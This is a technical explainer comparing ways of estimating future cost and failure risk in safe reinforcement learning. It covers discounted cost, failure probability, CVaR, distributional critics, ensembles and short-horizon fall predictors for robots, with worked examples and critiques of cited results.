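# Predicting future costs in reinforcement learning: distributional critics, ensembles and short-horizon predictors compared

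## What a risk predictor estimates: average cost, chance of failure and the worst cases

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings (for a robot, the angles and speeds of its joints), picks an action, and receives a reward, a number that scores the step. The surroundings then move to a new state and the cycle repeats. A policy is the rule the agent follows for picking actions. It can be random, so the agent may pick different actions in the same state. An episode is one complete run, from a starting state to a fall, a finished task or a time limit. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time.

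Safety is hard to specify through reward alone. A designer who subtracts a penalty for every collision has to decide in advance how much progress one collision is worth, and a badly chosen penalty produces a robot that either acts recklessly or stands still. Much of the field therefore tracks cost separately from reward. At each step the environment assigns a cost, a non-negative number for an unwanted event, and the agent has to collect as much reward as it can while keeping its cost under a limit, the cost budget. This set-up is called a constrained Markov decision process, and *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition. ("Markov" means that the current state and action carry all the available information about what comes next.) In the simulated running tasks studied in *Safe on Average, Unsafe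 in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026), each step above a speed limit has a cost of 1, an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, and the budget is 25.

An agent cannot stay within a cost budget just by reacting to costs after they occur. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) points out that a walking robot that scuffs a foot may be unharmed at the time but unable to recover several steps later. The agent therefore needs to forecast costs, which it does with a critic, a learned function that takes a state, or a state and an action, and estimates the reward or cost still to come.

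Future cost is random, though, so the designer has to choose which summary of it the critic should estimate. The usual summaries can rank two actions differently by danger. In an invented example, actions A and B both cost 10 on average. Action A costs 1 on each of steps 0 to 9 and nothing afterwards, like a robot that scrapes along a wall. Action B costs nothing with probability 0.9 and 100 at step 60 with probability 0.1, like a robot that takes a shortcut along a ledge and sometimes falls off.

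### Average cost

The cost-to-go is the total of all costs from a given state and action onward:

C = c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + γ³c₃ + …

Here cₖ is the cost k steps from now, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later costs. The most common target for a cost critic is the mean of C, Q = E[C]. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) compared seven ways of writing a safety constraint and attributed the popularity of this one to expected cost having the same structure as expected reward. The two can therefore be combined into a single objective (reward minus a weight times cost) that existing algorithms can optimise with few changes.

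Discounting keeps the sum finite when an episode has no fixed end. Rao and colleagues interpret γ as the probability that the episode continues for another step. Under this interpretation, γ = 0.99 means the episode has a 1% chance of ending at each step, and a cost counts only if the episode lasts long enough to reach it.

Discounting makes a large difference to the comparison between A and B. With γ = 0.99, the mean discounted cost of A is 1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99⁹ = 9.56, and that of B is 0.1 × 100 × 0.99⁶⁰ = 5.47. The two actions do the same average harm, but B's discounted cost is little more than half of A's because its harm arrives later. Preferring sooner to later may be sensible for reward, but it is hard to defend when the harm is a broken robot, because a fall at step 60 does as much damage as an earlier one.

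Another weakness of the mean, unrelated to discounting, is that it ignores variance. Zhang and Sjölund (2023), in *Risk-sensitive Actor-free Policy via Convex Optimization*, observe that training on expected cost will select a high-variance policy over a low-variance one whose expected cost is slightly higher. If A cost 10.1 instead of 10, training on the undiscounted mean would select B, despite its one-in-ten chance of disaster. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, sort safety requirements into three levels: constraints that always hold, constraints that hold with a stated probability, and constraints that training only encourages. They place a limit on expected total cost in the lowest level.

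### The chance of failure

Often the designer wants to know the probability of one particular failure, such as a fall. Let T be the number of steps until that failure, with T = ∞ if it never happens. The probability of failure within H steps is then P(T ≤ H).

Ju, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Continue, Abort, or Fall*, estimate the complement, P(T > H), for humanoid robots doing flips, and call it viability. They define failure as any part of the robot other than its feet touching the ground. They chose this over an event that was already available, the robot straying too far from its reference motion, because the robot often survives such deviations.

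The choice of event matters as much in the A/B example. A never fails if failure means the cost of 100, but if any cost counts, A always fails at step 0 and B fails only one time in ten. From here on, failure in this example means the cost of 100.

H matters just as much. A predictor with H = 40 gives 0 for action B, and one with H = 80 gives 0.1. Both are correct for their horizons. If the 40-step predictor runs at every step, its output will change to 0.1 at step 20, when the possible fall first comes within its window. That may leave time to stop the robot, but it is too late to help the agent choose between A and B at step 0.

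The other option is to do without a window and look arbitrarily far ahead. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained a critic to do this, and Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, adopted the same construction. The critic's output Q satisfies a recursion:

Q = c + (1 − c) γ E[Q′]

Here c is 1 if the current state is a failure and 0 if not, and Q′ is the critic's value at the next state and action. In a failed state, Q equals 1 and the factor (1 − c) removes the contribution of later states, so an episode counts at most one failure. In any other state, Q is γ times the average of Q′.

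On B's bad branch, Q is 1 at the fall, 0.99 one step earlier and 0.99⁶⁰ = 0.547 sixty steps earlier, when the agent makes its choice. Choosing B leads to that branch one time in ten, so its Q is 0.1 × 0.547 = 0.055. Thananjeyan and colleagues note that the recursion gives the true probability of failure when γ = 1, which for B is 0.1. A smaller γ gives a lower value, called the discounted failure probability, which is easy to misread. A designer who sets a threshold of 0.06 to limit risk to 6% will accept B, even though its true risk is 10%.

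Srinivasan and colleagues give a practical reason for keeping γ below 1, which is that discounting limits how far back in time the failure signal spreads. There is also a mathematical reason. *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary bellman operator* (2024) notes that the recursions behind safety critics typically lack a unique solution. For example, when γ = 1, setting Q = 1 everywhere satisfies the formula above whatever the real danger is, so in a task with no fixed end, a critic could predict certain failure in every state and still be self-consistent. Any γ below 1 rules that solution out.

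If each unsafe step is given a cost of 1, the expected total cost equals the probability of failure when a failure ends the episode, so the recursion isn't needed. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes the two as directly corresponding, but this is wrong when the agent can be unsafe on several steps. Wachi and colleagues state that, in general, the probability of ever being unsafe is at most the expected number of unsafe steps. For action A, if every step with a cost counts as unsafe, the probability is 1 and the expected number is 10.

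A limit on the expected number of failures also limits the probability of failure, because the probability can't exceed the expected count. Discounting breaks this guarantee, because late failures add little to the discounted count. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the excess over the permitted failure probability shrinks in proportion to 1 − γ as γ approaches 1. A tighter limit removes the excess but makes the agent more cautious. By the paper's formula, the limit for an episode of 1,000 steps must be about 2,300 times tighter with γ = 0.99, and about 1.7 times tighter with γ = 0.999.

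### The time of failure

An estimator can also predict the whole distribution of T. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) sets out the terms for this, which come from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last. The failure function F(t) = P(T ≤ t) is the probability that the event has happened by time t, and the survival function S(t) = 1 − F(t) is the probability that it has not. The hazard rate is the chance of failing right now, given survival so far. For B, survival is 1 up to step 59 and 0.9 from step 60 on, so the hazard is 0.1 at step 60 and 0 at every other step.

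Both probabilities above can be computed from this curve. The H-step failure probability is F(H), for any H. The discounted failure probability is E[γᵀ], where γᵀ is 0 when T is infinite. *ChronoSRL* (2026) uses the same kind of expectation for the time an agent takes to reach a goal.

E[γᵀ] combines the likelihood and timing of failure in one number, so neither can be recovered from it alone. B's 0.055 could come from a 5.5% chance of failing immediately or from certain failure at about step 289. An alarm should treat these cases very differently.

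An average time to failure doesn't show how likely failure is. *ChronoSRL* gives an example with two actions that take exactly 200 steps to reach the goal when they succeed, but the first succeeds in 90% of attempts and the second in 10%. A predictor trained only on the successful attempts gives both actions the same time. If the outcome were a fall instead of the goal, the two actions would get the same score even though one is nine times as likely to cause a fall.

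### The worst cases

A failure probability carries no information about size. A stumble and a drop from a roof both count as 1 if the designer labels both as failures. The expected cost includes size but averages it away. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the usual way to keep it. CVaR at level α is the average cost of the worst fraction α of outcomes, so at α = 0.1 it averages the worst tenth. As a formula:

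CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) × the integral of F⁻¹(u) for u from 1 − α to 1

F⁻¹(u) is the quantile function, the cost that outcomes stay at or below with probability u. CVaR comes from finance, where Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, proposed minimising it instead of the older value at risk, which is a single quantile. A single quantile can miss rare, large costs. B costs nothing nine times in ten, so its 90% value at risk is 0 and it looks harmless, while A's value at risk is 10. CVaR at 0.1 is 10 for A and 100 for B.

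One detail of the definition causes real mistakes. Many papers, Zhang and Sjölund among them, write CVaR as the average of C over the outcomes where C ≥ F⁻¹(1 − α). For smooth distributions the two formulas agree. For B they do not. F⁻¹(0.9) is 0, every outcome is at least 0, and the "worst tenth" turns out to be all of them, with an average of 10. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extended the theory to cases like this one, which turn up whenever the distribution comes from a finite sample. In reinforcement learning it always does. Tetteh and Fleming run each finished policy for 100 episodes, sort the costs and average the ten highest, which avoids the problem. (They use an example very close to B, with 90 episodes at cost 0 and 10 at cost 100, to show that a policy can meet a budget of 25 on average and exceed it fourfold in one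 episode out of ten.)

CVaR also depends on the chosen level α. B's CVaR is 100 at α = 0.1, 50 at α = 0.2, and 10 at α = 1, where CVaR equals the mean. With a smaller α, CVaR covers rarer disasters and averages fewer outcomes. Conventions also differ between papers. In work on rewards, the bad outcomes are the low ones, so *Ensemble Quantile Networks* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2021) averages the bottom fraction α of the distribution.

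The table sets the measures side by side, with γ = 0.99 wherever there is discounting.

| Quantity | Action A | Action B | Which looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean total cost | 10 | 10 | neither |
| Mean discounted cost | 9.56 | 5.47 | B |
| Probability of the large cost within 40 steps | 0 | 0 | neither |
| Probability of the large cost within 80 steps | 0 | 0.1 | A |
| Discounted failure probability | 0 | 0.055 | A |
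| CVaR at 0.1, total cost | 10 | 100 | A |
| CVaR at 0.1, discounted cost | 9.56 | 54.7 | A |

Discounting reduces B's CVaR by almost half but does not change the order of the two actions in this example. That result depends on when the fall happens. If it came at step 300, B's discounted CVaR would be about 4.9 and the order would reverse.

Which row to use depends on the application and can't be derived from the mathematics. The undiscounted mean is a fair summary if cost is money and the agent will run thousands of episodes, but a very poor one if the cost of 100 is the loss of the only robot.

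### Whose future, and counted from when

All of these quantities depend on what the agent does next, so each estimate applies to one policy. A state at the edge of a ledge is safe under a policy that backs away and deadly under one that runs forward. Ju, Liu and colleagues work with a humanoid that can continue its flip, abort and try to land on its feet, or fall in a way that protects its head and hands. They train one viability predictor for continuing and another for aborting. At the strongest disturbances they tested, the robot hit its head in 62% of runs under the continuing policy, 17% under the abort policy and 4% under the protective fall. The comparison is loose because the three behaviours serve different purposes and take over at different moments, but the differences are far too large for a single estimate of a state's danger to cover all three.

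A critic trained on old data can easily end up estimating the risk of a policy that is no longer in use. Srinivasan and colleagues found that if the data include a clumsy policy from early in training, even a careful action gets a high risk estimate, because reckless actions followed it in the data. They therefore train the critic on the policy whose actions the critic itself has filtered. Thananjeyan and colleagues use an agent that switches from its task policy to a separate recovery policy when the estimated risk is high, so they train the critic on the combined behaviour of the two.

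A critic's cost-to-go covers only the cost from the current state onward, usually discounted. The budget usually applies to the episodic cost, which is the undiscounted total over one complete episode. A cost-to-go below the budget therefore doesn't show that the episode will stay within it. If the budget is 25 and the agent has already accumulated a cost of 20, an undiscounted cost-to-go of 10 puts the episode on course for 30.

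The tail of the cost distribution also depends on whether it is measured from a given start or across episodes. Suppose one starting layout in ten is full of hazards and always costs exactly 100, while the other nine always cost exactly 0. The cost from any given start is certain, so a perfect critic would output a distribution with no spread. Across episodes, however, CVaR at 0.1 is 100. Tetteh and Fleming warn that the two risk quantities are related but not interchangeable, and a method that controls risk from each start can leave risk across episodes well over budget.

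### Chance and ignorance

The discussion so far assumes that the true distribution is known. A learned estimator has to work from data, and its forecast can be uncertain for two reasons.

Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread in outcomes caused by chance, either in the environment or in the policy's own random choices, and more data do not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data or an imperfect model, so more data can reduce it. Hoel and colleagues illustrate both with a self-driving car. When the car reaches an intersection with a blocked view, its uncertainty about whether another vehicle will emerge is aleatoric, because more training cannot resolve it. If the car has trained only on normal traffic and meets a speeding driver, its uncertainty is epistemic. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes the same distinction between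 inherently risky states and actions and a lack of accumulated information.

B's one-in-ten chance of a fall is aleatoric. If the agent has tried B only five times, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that it has never fallen. In that case, an estimator that fits the data perfectly will give B a cost of zero with no spread. That estimate leaves out the uncertainty that comes from having only five tries.

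Despite the textbook phrase "more data can reduce it", Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that epistemic uncertainty may not shrink when the extra data are of the same kind as the old. In Young's counterexample, a hidden coin decides the outcome in one region, and all the training data come from a second region where the coin makes no difference. One sample from the first region would remove the uncertainty, but a million more from the second would leave it unchanged. Similarly, if a robot has only ever walked on dry floors, more walking on dry floors will not reduce the uncertainty about how it behaves on wet ones. That uncertainty is still epistemic, because anyone who knew how the robot behaves on wet floors would not have it.

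### Three families of estimator

Three kinds of estimator are in common use, and their designers had different parts of this problem in mind.

A distributional critic predicts the whole distribution of the cost-to-go rather than only its mean. It is often a quantile critic, which represents the distribution as a set of predicted quantiles. A good one would show that B's cost is either zero or very high, and CVaR is easy to calculate from its upper quantiles. It usually learns by bootstrapping, which means training the estimate at one step toward the model's own estimate at the next. The spread of the distribution is meant to capture aleatoric uncertainty, but *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (Prasad, 2026) notes that a quantile critic's spread mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and that a distribution can look reasonable while matching nothing in the environment.

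An ensemble is a set of separately trained estimators of the same quantity. The members should agree where data are plentiful, but each extrapolates differently where data are missing, so designers treat their disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. If the members are themselves distributional critics, the total variance can be split into an epistemic and an aleatoric part. *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines the epistemic part as the variance across members at each quantile, averaged over the quantiles. The aleatoric part is the variance across quantiles after the members have been averaged at each quantile. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) writes the total as the sum of the two.

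Suppose two critics both predict that B costs either 0 or 100, but one gives the fall a probability of 0.05 and the other 0.15. Their quantiles differ only between the 85th and 95th percentiles, where one critic has 0 and the other 100. The total variance is 900, of which the formulas assign 250 to epistemic uncertainty and 650 to aleatoric. Either critic alone would give a variance (475 or 1,275) but would not show how much of it better data might change. Real ensembles may not disagree in the right places, and Young argues that their disagreement can reflect the training procedure more than any lack of data.

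A short-horizon predictor is the simplest of the three. It outputs the probability of failure, or of some cost, within the next H steps. It learns from yes-or-no labels (did the robot fall within H steps or not), so it needs no bootstrapping. The probability reflects chance within those steps, so this predictor also targets aleatoric uncertainty, but only for one event and without measuring how bad that event is. It has no separate output for uncertainty due to lack of data, so a prediction of 0.5 may mean that half of all robots in this state fall, or that the training data contained no such state. Ju, Peters and Arenz address this by training several predictors and applying CVaR across them, so that the most pessimistic predictors determine the estimate. This CVaR is taken over the models' predictions and doesn't measure how costly the worst falls are.

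## Building a short-horizon failure predictor

The yes-or-no labels for a short-horizon predictor usually come from the agent's own record of failures. An early predictor of this kind came from a study of forgetting, *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018; first version 2016). The study examined agents that use a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the future reward of each action. As such an agent learns to avoid a catastrophe, catastrophes disappear from its recent training data. The network's estimates for the dangerous states then drift until the agent returns to those states and has to fail again to relearn to avoid them.

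Lipton and colleagues' remedy, intrinsic fear, is a second network that estimates the probability of a catastrophe within the next k steps, where k is the "fear radius". When an episode ends in a catastrophe, its last k states go into a danger buffer and the earlier ones into a safe buffer. Catastrophes are rare enough that the danger buffer can keep all of them. Each training batch is half danger states, labelled 1, and half safe states, labelled 0. The method then subtracts λF(s′) from the DQN's training target, where F(s′) is the fear network's output at the next state and λ sets the size of the penalty. This penalty does little harm if good behaviour rarely involves danger. Lipton and colleagues prove that when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an optimal policy enters the danger zone with probability at most ε, the penalty lowers the achievable average reward by at most λε.

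"Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear" tests a fear model, which predicts whether a catastrophe is near, on a toy game in which the player earns more reward higher up a hill but dies by stepping over the edge. A plain DQN kept dying periodically, while every agent with a fear model stopped dying within 14 runs. Replaying catastrophes to the DQN more often, without a fear model, gave no improvement, so learning to avoid the states near a catastrophe seems to matter as well as remembering the catastrophe itself. Results on Atari games were less uniform. In *Seaquest*, the fear model raised the score but left the rate of catastrophes about the same.

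### From episodes to labels

To build a short-horizon failure predictor, the designer runs the policy, records every state and the step of any failure, and picks a horizon H. Each state gets the label y = 1 if a failure follows within H steps and y = 0 if not. If a robot falls at step 200 and H = 25, states 175 to 199 get a 1 and states 0 to 174 get a 0.

One fall therefore produces 25 positive examples of the same event. A random split would put near-copies in both the training and test data and make the predictor look better than it is. *CoFreeVLA* (Liu, Ou and Zhang, 2026) avoids this by splitting its 200,000 samples by whole trajectory. Its predictor estimates whether a robot's two arms will collide during the next 16 planned actions. The plan is one of the predictor's inputs, and a geometric checker supplies the labels, so the arms don't have to collide to produce a positive example.

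When a time limit ends an episode before any failure, the correct labels for its last states are uncertain. Suppose the horizon is 25 steps and an episode ends at step 1,000 without a fall. State 975 is followed by 25 safe steps, so its label is 0. State 990 is followed by only ten, and the other fifteen were never observed. Lipton and colleagues leave such states out, because their algorithm adds a state to the safe buffer only after the agent has survived past it for longer than the fear radius. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, instead label every state of a failure-free episode as safe. With their longest horizon, 80 steps, this means guessing about 80 labels per episode. The guesses are usually right when failures are rare, but they are wrong if a robot is already toppling when the time limit ends the episode.

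Survival analysis wastes less data. State 990 shows that the time to failure T was more than ten steps, and a model that predicts the whole distribution of T can learn from this by maximising log P(T > 10) for that state. If the episode ended because the robot finished its task, no correction is needed, because there are no later steps in which it could fail. If a human operator or a recovery policy took over, the designer should treat the takeover as a cut-off, because what follows no longer shows what the original policy would have done.

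The next problem is that failures are rare. If a robot falls once every 10,000 steps and H = 25, only 0.25% of states have label 1, and a model that always predicts safety is right 99.75% of the time. One fix is Lipton and colleagues' half-and-half batches. Ju, Peters and Arenz draw 80% of each batch from states that led to failure. Liu and colleagues oversample near misses and put extra weight on missed collisions. Rebalancing raises the predicted probabilities above the true frequencies, so a designer has to correct the outputs before treating them as probabilities.

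The usual training loss is cross-entropy, where p is the predicted probability of failure:

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

If 3 in 10 visits to a state end in failure within H steps, the average loss for that state is lowest when the predictor outputs p = 0.3. So without reweighting, the predictor's output estimates P(T ≤ H), the probability of failure within H steps.

### A receding-horizon critic for a walking robot

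Ju, Peters and Arenz extend this method on a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. They reverse the labels, so 1 means the robot stays up for the next H steps. Their critic outputs a score h, which the logistic function turns into a probability of staying safe, so a score of 0 means 50% and a score of 2 means 88%. They prefer the version that takes both the state and the action as inputs.

Safe states have a weight of 1 in the loss. A state n steps before a failure has a weight of 0.95ⁿ, on the grounds that a distant failure is weaker evidence that the present state is dangerous. At n = 25 the weight is 0.28.

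This weighting can make the predicted failure probability too low, which the paper does not discuss. If half of all robots fall from a given state, always 25 steps later, the falls have a weight of 0.28 and the survivals a weight of 1. The loss is then lowest at a predicted probability of 0.28/1.28 = 0.22, less than half the true value. Filling 80% of each batch with unsafe states pushes the estimate back up, but the two effects need not cancel, so the output is better read as a danger score than as a probability.

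The critic uses separate buffers for safe and unsafe states, for much the same reason as the fear model. As the policy improves, falls become rare, so a single mixed buffer would fill with safe walking and the critic would get worse at predicting earlier kinds of failure.

A second loss term links the scores at consecutive steps. It comes from control barrier functions, a tool from control theory in which a system stays safe as long as a certain score doesn't fall too quickly. For a safe state, the critic pays a penalty unless

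h(next) ≥ h(now) − 0.5 × (h(now) − 0.5)

A score of 2.5 may therefore drop to 1.5 in one step without penalty, but no further. The closer the score is to the safety margin of 0.5, the less it may drop. According to the text, the score should fall in unsafe states, but the printed formula is looser and penalizes a score of −1.5 only if it rises by more than 1. Two smaller terms penalize large network weights and scores that change sharply with tiny changes in the input. Ju, Peters and Arenz train five such critics and combine them cautiously.

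To choose the horizon, they compared H = 1, 10, 25 and 50. They trained on flat ground and tested on flat and uneven ground, with pushes twice as strong as in training or with noise in the robot's actions. The critic corrected the robot's actions throughout, so the test measured how well the robot walked, not how accurate the predictions were. H = 1 reacted too late. H = 50 made the robot overcautious, which lowered its reward and, in some conditions, its success rate. H = 25, or half a second, was the most consistent choice. The paper shows these results only as curves, so the size of its advantage is hard to quantify. The paper's list of hyperparameters also gives H = 5, which contradicts the recommendation in the text.

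In the same paper, Ju, Peters and Arenz compare the critic with a predictor in the style of SafeFall, a 2025 system that detects when a humanoid is about to fall and switches to a protective policy. SafeFall's labels depend on position within the episode. In their version, the first two-thirds of an episode count as safe, the last 100 milliseconds (five steps) as unsafe, and everything between as ambiguous. They tested both predictors on the four-legged robot under strong pushes.

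| Measure | Ground | Receding-horizon critic | SafeFall-style predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed failures | flat | 8.0% | 16.8% |
| Missed failures | uneven | 17.6% | 24.8% |
| False alarms | flat | 7.4% | 1.6% |
| False alarms | uneven | 6.1% | 1.3% |
| Average warning | flat | 30.0 steps (0.60 s) | 12.1 steps (0.24 s) |
| Average warning | uneven | 24.8 steps (0.50 s) | 16.8 steps (0.34 s) |

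(The paper's own wording is the other way round. It calls missed failures "false positives", because its positive class is "safe".)

The critic misses fewer failures and warns earlier, but it raises over four times as many false alarms. SafeFall warns later partly because its labels mark only the last five steps as unsafe. For the same reason, the table's error rates cover only the last five steps of each episode. The critic's average warning time on flat ground is also odd. If H was 25, an alarm 30 steps before a fall is a false alarm by the critic's labels, but here it counts as an early success.

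A more serious problem is that the reported accuracies, 61.6% for the critic and 62.0% for the other predictor on flat ground, don't fit the error rates. If the critic misses 8.0% of unsafe episodes and raises alarms in 7.4% of safe ones, its accuracy must lie between 92.0% and 92.6%. Even if both rates were shares of all episodes, accuracy would be about 85%. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the comparison is decent evidence that longer labels give earlier warnings, but it doesn't reliably show how often either predictor is right.

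### Predicting when failure comes

A yes-or-no label is the same for a fall in 2 steps and a fall in 24 steps. Mani and colleagues train a "steps-to-cost" model that distinguishes them. It outputs a probability for each possible number of steps until the next cost, up to a horizon, plus a final category for no cost within the horizon. The label is the number of steps that passed before the cost, and the loss is the negative log of the probability the model gave to that number. They group the steps into bins of four, with a horizon of 80 steps in two navigation tasks and 40 elsewhere. Adding the probabilities in the first one, two or three bins gives the probability of a cost within 4, 8 or 12 steps, so one model can replace several yes-or-no predictors.

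The policy receives the predictor's output as an extra input, alongside the robot's ordinary observations, rather than as an alarm. With CPO, a standard algorithm that limits expected cost, this reduced a simulated hand's pen drops during training from 6,667 to 4,797 and raised its final reward from 4,154 to 7,176. In a driving simulator, success rose from 9% to 47% and the total cost accumulated during training fell from 2,715 to 1,997, although the success rate varied by 34 points across the five runs. In a navigation task, reward nearly doubled but cost per step fell by only 7%. (The paper elsewhere gives this fall as 20%, which its own figures don't support.) These results show that the policy benefits from the prediction, but they don't show that the predicted times are accurate.

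In one of their ablations, giving the policy a single number, the expected chance of reaching an unsafe state, didn't help CPO, which already has a cost critic. In another, on the driving task, lengthening the model's horizon improved performance up to about 50 steps and then made it slightly worse.

*CoFreeVLA* provides some evidence that predicting time also helps. Besides the collision probability, its network estimates the time to collision and the smallest distance between the arms. In episodes where the system blocked an action, the robot recovered and finished its task 82% of the time with these two outputs and 70% without them. The overall collision rate fell from 29% to 25%, but with 150 trials per version, that difference could easily be chance.

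Mani and colleagues motivate their method with an experiment in Island Navigation, a small grid world where the agent has to reach a goal without stepping into water. They trained DQN agents with and without an extra input, the true distance to the nearest water cell. The DQN without it learned to shuttle between two or three cells near the start until time ran out, while the DQN with it learned to reach the goal. They also trained C51, a variant that learns a distribution of future reward, and BootstrapDQN, an ensemble variant. They don't report giving either variant the true distance.

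So the experiment shows that perfect safety information helps a DQN. It doesn't test a learned steps-to-cost model, because the environment supplied the distance. It also doesn't show that such a model predicts cost better than a distributional critic or an ensemble, since C51 and BootstrapDQN were estimating reward.

### Direct labels or bootstrapping

Instead of waiting for the outcome, a predictor can bootstrap, as the failure critics of Srinivasan and colleagues and of Thananjeyan and colleagues do. In principle the two methods agree, and *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for the probability that a robot completes its task. The chance of success now is the average of the chances one step later, so a regression that works backward from the final outcome, one step at a time, gives the same answer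 as a regression on the outcome itself. The proof assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit at every step, and the practical differences between the methods all arise because these assumptions don't hold.

With a fixed window there is an extra complication. The next state's H-step window ends one step too late, so a predictor for H steps can't train on its own output. It needs the predictor for H − 1:

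p_H(s) = E[f′ + (1 − f′) p_{H−1}(s′)]

Here f′ is 1 if the next state s′ is a failure and 0 if not. A designer would have to learn a separate predictor for each horizon just to avoid waiting H steps for the label. At 50 steps per second and H = 25, that wait is half a second.

Bootstrapping has an advantage over direct labels when outcomes are noisy. Suppose a rarely used path leads to a busy junction, and one in ten robots that pass the junction soon falls. The data contain five trips along the path and a thousand through the junction. The five trips may well include no fall, as with the five tries of action B, and direct labels would then make the path look perfectly safe. A bootstrapped critic gives the path the junction's estimate, which is based on a thousand outcomes. A neural network trained on direct labels can gain some of this advantage by treating similar states alike, but only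 if it represents the path and the junction similarly.

The disadvantage is that errors spread the same way. If the junction's estimate is wrong, so is the estimate for every state that leads to it, and early in training most estimates are wrong. Information about a failure also moves back only one step per update. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in three simulated tasks with a Unitree G1 humanoid: walking on flat ground, walking on rough ground, and avoiding moving obstacles. Its estimators predict the worst value that a safety signal will ever reach, not failure within H steps, but the choice between direct labels and bootstrapping is the same. One-step bootstrapping gave about 22% of the possible warning time in all three tasks, while direct labels gave over 99%.

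An estimator that always predicts danger would score 100% on that measure, so the average error in the predicted value is a useful check. Direct labels still do better on this second measure, with an error of 0.05 against 1.04 on flat ground and 0.14 against 0.18 with obstacles. Their advantage therefore depends on the task, and is smaller than the warning times suggest.

Chen and colleagues consider direct labels ideal but often unavailable, because a label that covers all future time requires a complete episode. A short-horizon predictor mostly avoids this problem, since each of its labels requires only H more steps. Chen and colleagues' method is a compromise that follows the real episode for a random number of steps and then sometimes bootstraps. It provided at least 98% of the possible warning time when it followed the episode for an average of 100 steps, and 45% to 57% when the average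 was two steps.

On the physical robot, the ranking was less clear. When people pushed it on flat ground, the two-step version gave 84% of the possible warning and the 100-step version gave 81%, a difference well within the variation between trials. Chen and colleagues suggest that noisy sensors make long forecasts less reliable. With thrown balls, whose flight is smooth and predictable, the 100-step version did clearly better, giving 74% of the possible warning compared with 49% for the two-step version.

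Another reason long safe stretches make bootstrapping hard is that the failure signal fades as it passes back through them. With a discount factor of 0.99, the target 300 steps before an inevitable failure is 0.05, about the size of an ordinary network error. Even without discounting, a network that falls 2% short of its target at every step passes back only 13% of the signal over 100 steps. *ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a bootstrapped critic to estimate a self-driving system's collision risk, and adds a term for the distance to the nearest vehicle because collisions alone give too sparse a signal. Direct labels don't fade in this way, but they change abruptly at the horizon. With a 25-step horizon, a state 25 steps before a fall gets a 1 and the almost identical state before it gets a 0.

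Old data cause more trouble for direct labels than for bootstrapped critics. A stored label records what happened next under an earlier policy, and only a new run can update it. A bootstrapped critic that takes actions as input can reuse an old transition by evaluating the current policy's action in the state that followed. Mani and colleagues note that fresh data alone are too few and too difficult to collect, while the full history describes policies no longer in use. They keep a buffer of recent experience and discard the oldest. In their tests this worked better than using only the current policy's data, though they were evaluating an input to the policy, which did not have to be a correct probability. A short horizon limits the error from old data because each label includes only H steps of outdated behaviour.

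### What a short horizon misses

The loss from ignoring everything after H steps is easy to bound. Suppose that each step costs at most 1, and that the estimate covers steps 0 to H − 1. The part of the discounted cost-to-go that it misses is

γᴴc_H + γᴴ⁺¹c_{H+1} + … ≤ γᴴ(1 + γ + γ² + …) = γᴴ/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, the cost-to-go can't exceed 100. A 25-step estimate may miss up to 77.8 of that, and a 100-step estimate up to 36.6. The bound on the missed part first falls below 1 at 459 steps. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Kline and Wei, 2026) bounds the covered part by (1 − γᴴ⁺¹)/(1 − γ). Its sum runs over steps 0 to H, one more step than here, so it misses at most γᴴ⁺¹/(1 − γ).

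The bound describes the worst case, in which every later step has the maximum cost. If a failure happens at most once, the predictor misses only the probability that it comes after step H, but that can still be most of the risk. For example, if a robot has a 0.1% chance of falling at every step, a perfect 25-step predictor outputs a reassuring 2.5% throughout. Over a 1,000-step episode, however, the robot has a 63% chance of falling. The predictor is correct at every step, but its output is a poor guide to whether the episode will stay within its cost budget.

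A short horizon also misses harm that the agent commits itself to long before it happens, as it does when it chooses action B. Mani and colleagues give the example of a long one-way track that ends in an unsafe state. The agent can't avoid that state once it is on the track, but their model would rate the first state on the track as safe. They don't think such cases are typical of robots. That is plausible for balance, where a robot falls within a second or so of stumbling, but less plausible for a robot that drives down a ramp too steep to climb back up.

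### Choosing H

The horizon has to leave enough time for the intervention to work, so the right length depends on the intervention. Lipton and colleagues tested a short fear radius on Cart-Pole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Some agents survived for millions of steps, while others kept failing. In the bad runs, the fear model reacted exactly five moves before each catastrophe, which was too late to save the pole. They settled on a radius of 20. In the hill game, a radius of 5 was fine because the agent can escape by taking a few steps back.

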